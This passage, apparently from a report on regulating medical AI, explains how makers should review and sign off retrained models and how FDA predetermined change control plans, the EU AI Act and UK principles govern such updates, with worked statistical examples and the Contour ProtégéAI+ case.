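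When a model writes text, a reviewer may have no list of wrong answers to read. *RETAIN* (2024) presents a tool for such cases that uses a language model to describe how one version's outputs differ from another's. A reviewer could use these descriptions to decide which notes to read.

The maker also has to set the criteria for rejection before the test. The reviewer should be able to reject a candidate for a reason nobody foresaw, but not to approve one that fails a listed criterion. Otherwise, the reviewer could let good scores elsewhere excuse a failure that the criteria were meant to catch.

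Suppose the tuning data show the same pattern of errors as the test set did for the scanner candidate. The sign-off record might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The June candidate and the deployed model, each with its threshold and image processing |
| Reviewer | A named radiologist outside the development team |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Reject if new misses cluster on one scanner or ward, or if nobody can explain a large change in the feedback |
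| Evidence read | 30 newly wrong cases, 60 corrected ones, and a summary of what changed in the training data |
| Judgment before seeing the gate's result | Reject, because all 12 new misses came from the portable scanner |
| Gate's result | Pass |
| Decision and reason | Rejected. Patients in intensive care would lose more than other patients would gain |
| Follow-up | Investigate rejected flags from intensive care, and add a test for this scanner to the gate |

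A written reason lets somebody check later whether the reviewer was right. If the record for an approved update contains only the word "approved", nobody can tell whether the reviewer missed a problem or saw it and thought it tolerable.

The maker can test its reviewers with seeded faults, meaning candidates it knows to be bad. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how many of these a reviewer catches unaided. It also argues that somebody who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing. That standard is too harsh when there are only a few updates a year, because there may have been nothing to override. Seeding gives a clearer answer but takes many trials. A reviewer who caught all four seeded candidates in a year might still have a true catch rate as low as 47%, while one who caught 20 out of 20 stored examples would probably catch at least 86%. The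 release software must make it impossible to install a seeded candidate.

Not every update needs the same review. DORA warns that treating all changes alike takes attention away from the risky ones. Besides risk and reversibility, Abou Mrad and colleagues would consider how many patients and decisions a change affects and how much clinicians oversee the system. One radiologist might sign off a routine retraining in an afternoon, while a new model design, or a flag that doctors will act on before any radiologist has read the image, might need a panel. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* recommends that governance committees include data scientists, clinicians, legal and ethical experts, and patients.

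It is hard to tell in advance which updates are small. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. The maker should therefore base the level of review on how much the model's answers have changed, and for whom, rather than on what the developers meant to change. The scanner candidate's cluster of new misses on one scanner should be enough to send it to a full review, even though the candidate changed only 4.5% of the answers on the test set.

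## What regulators allow to change without a new review

Even if the maker has signed off on an update, the law may require an outside review, and in the US retraining often triggers one. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

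### The legal basis

Congress added these plans to US law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the FDA attach conditions to a plan, such as performance requirements, instructions for users, and a duty to notify people if the device stops working as intended. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, the section covers every type of device, not just software, and plans are optional. A maker without one can still submit each significant change separately.

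The FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and published a new version in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025) reports in *RA/QA News Roll* that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The substance seems to have stayed the same, since Brown and Szewczyk's (2025) summary of the August version, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, matches the earlier text on the parts of a plan, the testing and the worked examples.

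The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a different approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, a significant change that departs from it needs a new submission. Without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What goes into a plan

The first part of a plan, the Description of Modifications, lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from more makes of scanner, and improving performance in a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for the pneumothorax model could cover monthly retraining to reduce false alarms, but not learning to diagnose lung cancer.

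The second part, the Modification Protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers how the maker will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change, what triggers a new training run, and how the maker will limit overfitting.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. This is the gate.
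- **Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the maker will monitor it. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rollback.

The third part, the Impact Assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and their combined effect. For example, a new image-processing step and a new threshold in the pneumothorax model could each be harmless alone but cause false alarms when combined.

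The FDA asks whether a maker that can rerun old cases through an updated model will do so, and whether it will tell patients when the new result differs in a way that matters. For most pneumothorax cases the new result would come too late to help, but rerunning old cases through a model that looks for slow-growing disease could identify patients who still need treatment.

### Automatic and local updates

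The maker has to state whether software will install each change automatically. The FDA counts a change as manual if any step requires human input, action, review or a decision. If a pneumothorax model retrains and tests itself but waits for a radiologist's sign-off, the change would count as manual.

The FDA says it will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but it notes that they add complexity and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change. For example, the pneumothorax plan could allow automatic release only when a candidate changes fewer than 2% of the answers on the test set. The scanner candidate, which changed 4.5%, would then have gone to a person.

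The plan also has to distinguish global updates, which are the same everywhere, from local ones, which adapt the device to a hospital or a patient. For local updates, the maker must explain what conditions at a site would justify a change. A local version could suit a hospital's scanners better, but it would need its own evidence. A hospital with 30 pneumothoraces a month would take almost seven months to collect 200 positive cases, the number in the global test set.

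### Fewer alarms in intensive care

The guidance gives a hypothetical example of intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the maker's plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

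The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but the test might work like this. Suppose the original software detects 360 of 400 episodes of instability (90%) and gives false alarms in 300 of 2,000 stable periods. The retrained version detects 13 episodes that the original missed and misses 17 that it detected, so it detects 356 in total (89%). It also avoids 100 of the original's false alarms but gives 40 new ones.

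The fall in false alarms is clearly significant. Sensitivity has fallen by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the lower end of the plausible range is

−1 − 1.645 × 1.4 ≈ −3.3 points

With a margin of 5 points, the maker could release the update without a new submission. It would then revise the labelling, tell users, and document the change. With a margin of 3 points, the same update would fail, so the plan's safety depends heavily on the margin, which the FDA and the maker agree on before anyone has seen a candidate update.

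In the example's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the maker discovers that it can predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this improvement, because the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one, which helps protect later gains. Performance can still decline over several updates. With a 5-point margin, for example, an early update could raise sensitivity from 90% to 95%, and two later ones could lower it to 91% and then 87% while staying within the margin on both comparisons.

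The labels would be a more serious problem for a real product. As with the shock model, successful treatment can make a correct alarm look false in the patient's record, and the FDA does not specify in its example how the maker decides which alarms were false.

### When an update misses its criteria

The FDA wants each plan to state that if an update fails its evaluation and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the update. The old version stays in use. The maker can submit the new version for ordinary review or ask the FDA to authorise a revised plan.

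The one exception is that the maker may test again if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the specifics of the plan. This is sensible if, for example, the server corrupted half the images. But a maker that looks hard enough after every failure may often find a reason to retest. A candidate only as good as the deployed model has a 42% chance of passing the simplest gate in one attempt, and about a 66% chance of passing at least once in two attempts on fresh cases. The maker should therefore decide before the first test which faults justify a second attempt.

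A maker can withhold an update without departing from its plan, so the person who signs off can still reject one that has passed every test.

The criteria are harder to change, because the FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new submission. A maker that learns its metric is a poor guide to patient care can stop releasing updates or add its own checks, but it generally cannot replace the metric without a new submission.

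### Which premises the guidance covers

The guidance touches on all six premises behind the update loop, mostly through questions for the maker to answer. It sets few numerical standards.

| Premise | What the FDA asks about | What the maker has to propose |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are true | How many clinicians label cases, their qualifications, how they settle disagreements, and whether errors in the labels match the device's own | The number of readers, and whether feedback can label test cases |
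| The gain is not chance | Sample size, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | The margin and the size of the test set |
| The test cases are independent | How developers are kept away from test data, and what protects a test set that the maker uses repeatedly | The number of uses and any correction for them |
| The metric tracks clinical value | The clinical reasons for the criteria, and whether a gain in one metric causes an unacceptable loss in another | The metrics and the acceptable trade-offs |
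| No important group loses | Performance in high-risk groups and with different ways of acquiring images | The list of groups and the loss allowed in each |
| Future patients resemble the tested ones | How newer data will replace older data, and how the maker will monitor the device | How recent the test cases must be |

The question about label errors is especially useful because a maker that answers it honestly would struggle to defend a test set labelled from clinician feedback.

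The listed questions do not cover whether treatment has prevented the outcome that the model predicts. The maker has to explain how its data will keep up with changes in clinical practice, but a model changing its own data is a different problem. A plan for the shock model described earlier could answer every question and still allow an update that silences useful alarms.

The FDA can refuse a weak plan, so the maker is not entirely free on the matters in the third column. But the agency reviews the plan, not each later candidate. When the maker submits the device again for another reason, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether updates already made under the plan were adequate. It asks for a summary of them to understand how the device now performs.

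A maker using the 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk devices, has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier product had a plan, the law requires the maker to compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, before any updates under the plan. Otherwise, a product that had gradually declined could become the standard for its competitors. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

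### Plans in use

There is little public evidence on how well these plans work. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) refers to a "burgeoning global adoption" of them, but a speaker quoted in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* said there was limited information about which devices had one. An early plan, for Apple's watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms, defined the range of changes Apple could make to the algorithms. The FDA now records in its public database whether each clearance included a plan, which should make plans easier to count. Finding out whether the updates helped patients would require the makers' test results and data from use.

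One of the more detailed public accounts concerns Contour ProtégéAI+, which MIM Software makes and GE HealthCare sells. It outlines organs on CT and MR scans to help clinicians prepare radiotherapy. In February 2025, the FDA cleared a version that had no plan. It cleared the next version, which included one, on March 27, 2026 (FDA, 2026), and GE HealthCare (2026) announced it in June.

The plan covers five kinds of change. Two add new models, two retrain existing ones, and one applies existing CT models to images from certain radiotherapy machines. A retrained model may outline an organ only if it passes at least two of these three tests:

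| Test | What the retrained model must achieve |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference outline (Dice score, from 0 to 1) | A score above a threshold based on earlier published results, and non-inferior to the latest release |
| Average distance between the two boundaries | Less than 3 mm, and non-inferior to the latest release |
| Trial users' rating | An average of at least 3 out of 5 |

MIM Software also measures how much of the outlines a clinician would have to redraw, which correlates with editing time. It checks results by age, sex, scanner and other characteristics. When an update is ready, the company contacts customers and sends them release notes, and they decide whether to install it.

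The criteria for this check are fixed in advance, but the two-out-of-three rule makes it more lenient than it first appears. The company used the same kind of rule when it compared the FDA-cleared version with an older outlining method. Trial users gave the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, an average of 2.6 on the company's scale, where 2 means an outline needs major edits and 3 means it needs minor ones. The outline passed because it did well enough on the other two tests.

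Small samples were a bigger problem. For 12 of the 28 structures, the company had too few cases to demonstrate equivalence on one of the two measurements, overlap or distance, so those structures qualified on the other measurement and the users' rating. All the test scans for the brain model came from one institution, although the FDA's guidance says test data should generally come from several sites. In the subgroup checks, the company reported non-inferiority for structures with as few as three cases. Three cases could reveal a complete failure but not a moderate drop in performance.

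Under the plan, later subgroup checks can pass by showing either non-inferiority or "statistical homogeneity". If homogeneity means only that a test found no significant difference between groups, this is another "no detected harm" rule, which is easier to pass with smaller groups.

The model could also get gradually worse over a series of updates, a problem called bio-creep, because the non-inferiority tests compare a retrained model with the latest release, not with the version the FDA cleared. The fixed limits prevent an unlimited decline, but the limit on distance, 3 mm, is loose for some organs. The model's outline of the left eye was 0.6 mm from the reference on average, so it could become several times less accurate and still be within the limit. The overlap threshold would probably catch this, but an outline can fail the overlap test and pass the other two.

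These weaknesses matter less for this product than they would for a pneumothorax flag. Clinicians have to review the outlines and correct them if necessary, and a poor outline is visible on the screen in a way that a missed pneumothorax is not. The plan allows retraining on better or more diverse data, but it is not a full feedback loop, because the public summary does not mention collecting clinicians' corrections for retraining and people decide when to install each release.

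### The duty to approve each change

A plan removes the need for a new submission, but the manufacturer must still control changes internally. Since February 2, 2026, US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device makers. In its letter to MIM Software, the FDA states that manufacturers must review and approve design changes, and document those approvals, even when the changes need no outside review.

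This duty isn't new, because the previous US rules also required makers to review and approve design changes. But if software retrains, tests and installs a model overnight, it is unclear who has approved the change. The maker could argue that it approved the procedure in advance and that each update only follows it. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic updates suggests that this might be acceptable, but neither the guidance nor the letter settles the question. For the pneumothorax model, a named radiologist's sign-off on each candidate is the simplest way to produce the required record.

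The maker's quality system also affects whether the FDA will authorize a plan. The FDA must refuse a plan for a device in the highest-risk class if the maker's manufacturing controls do not meet the rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance if the maker's failures to meet those rules are likely to pose a serious risk to health. These conditions make sense because the agency relies on the maker to follow the plan and record failed tests without outside supervision.

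### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats planned changes similarly. Medical AI that needs an outside assessment under EU device law counts as high-risk. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

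That exemption applies only to the AI Act. The maker must still follow the EU's medical device rules, under which the body that certified the device may need to approve a significant change. A US plan therefore does not carry over to Europe, so a company that sells the same pneumothorax model in both places may be able to release an update in one before the other.

The Act deals more directly than the US guidance with models that affect their own data. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This risk arises when radiologists accept a model's errors and the maker trains the next version on them. The article does not prescribe a method, but using independent labels or records from wards without the model would be reasonable ways to comply.

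These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2, 2028.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five principles for change control plans in 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and designed around the product's whole life. The principles are not law, so following them does not by itself exempt an update from review.

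### Models that hospitals build or adapt

A US change control plan exists only as part of a device's marketing authorisation. A hospital that trains a model on its own records and uses it only on its own patients often does not seek authorisation, so it has no plan that a regulator has reviewed, and it can choose its own labels, test set and margin. A better test score is no safer a basis for updating the model there, because a single hospital has fewer cases than a company that collects them from many sites, and the people who built the model may work alongside those who approve it.

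The boundary is becoming harder to draw because some companies now sell models they expect hospitals to adapt. The FDA Group describes a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about vision language models, which analyse images and produce text. The company asks whether such a model is a medical device if the seller expects a hospital to train it further on the hospital's own data. It also asks whether the model is a finished device or only a component, and how it fits the exemption that keeps the FDA from regulating the practice of medicine.

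Who is responsible for the gate would depend on whether the seller's model counts as a finished device or only a component. If it is a finished device, the seller's plan could include local updates, and the seller would have to specify how each hospital should test them. If it is a component, the hospital might be the device's maker, and perhaps nobody outside the hospital would check its updates. The FDA is still developing its approach to such models and published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026.

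EU law is more explicit about devices that hospitals make for themselves. A hospital can use its own device without an outside assessment if the device meets the general safety requirements and the hospital manages it under a quality system and does not transfer it to another organisation. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, review experience from clinical use, and correct any problems. A hospital that retrained its own pneumothorax model every month would therefore have some legal duty to look for harm, but no outside body would have to approve its gate before the first update.
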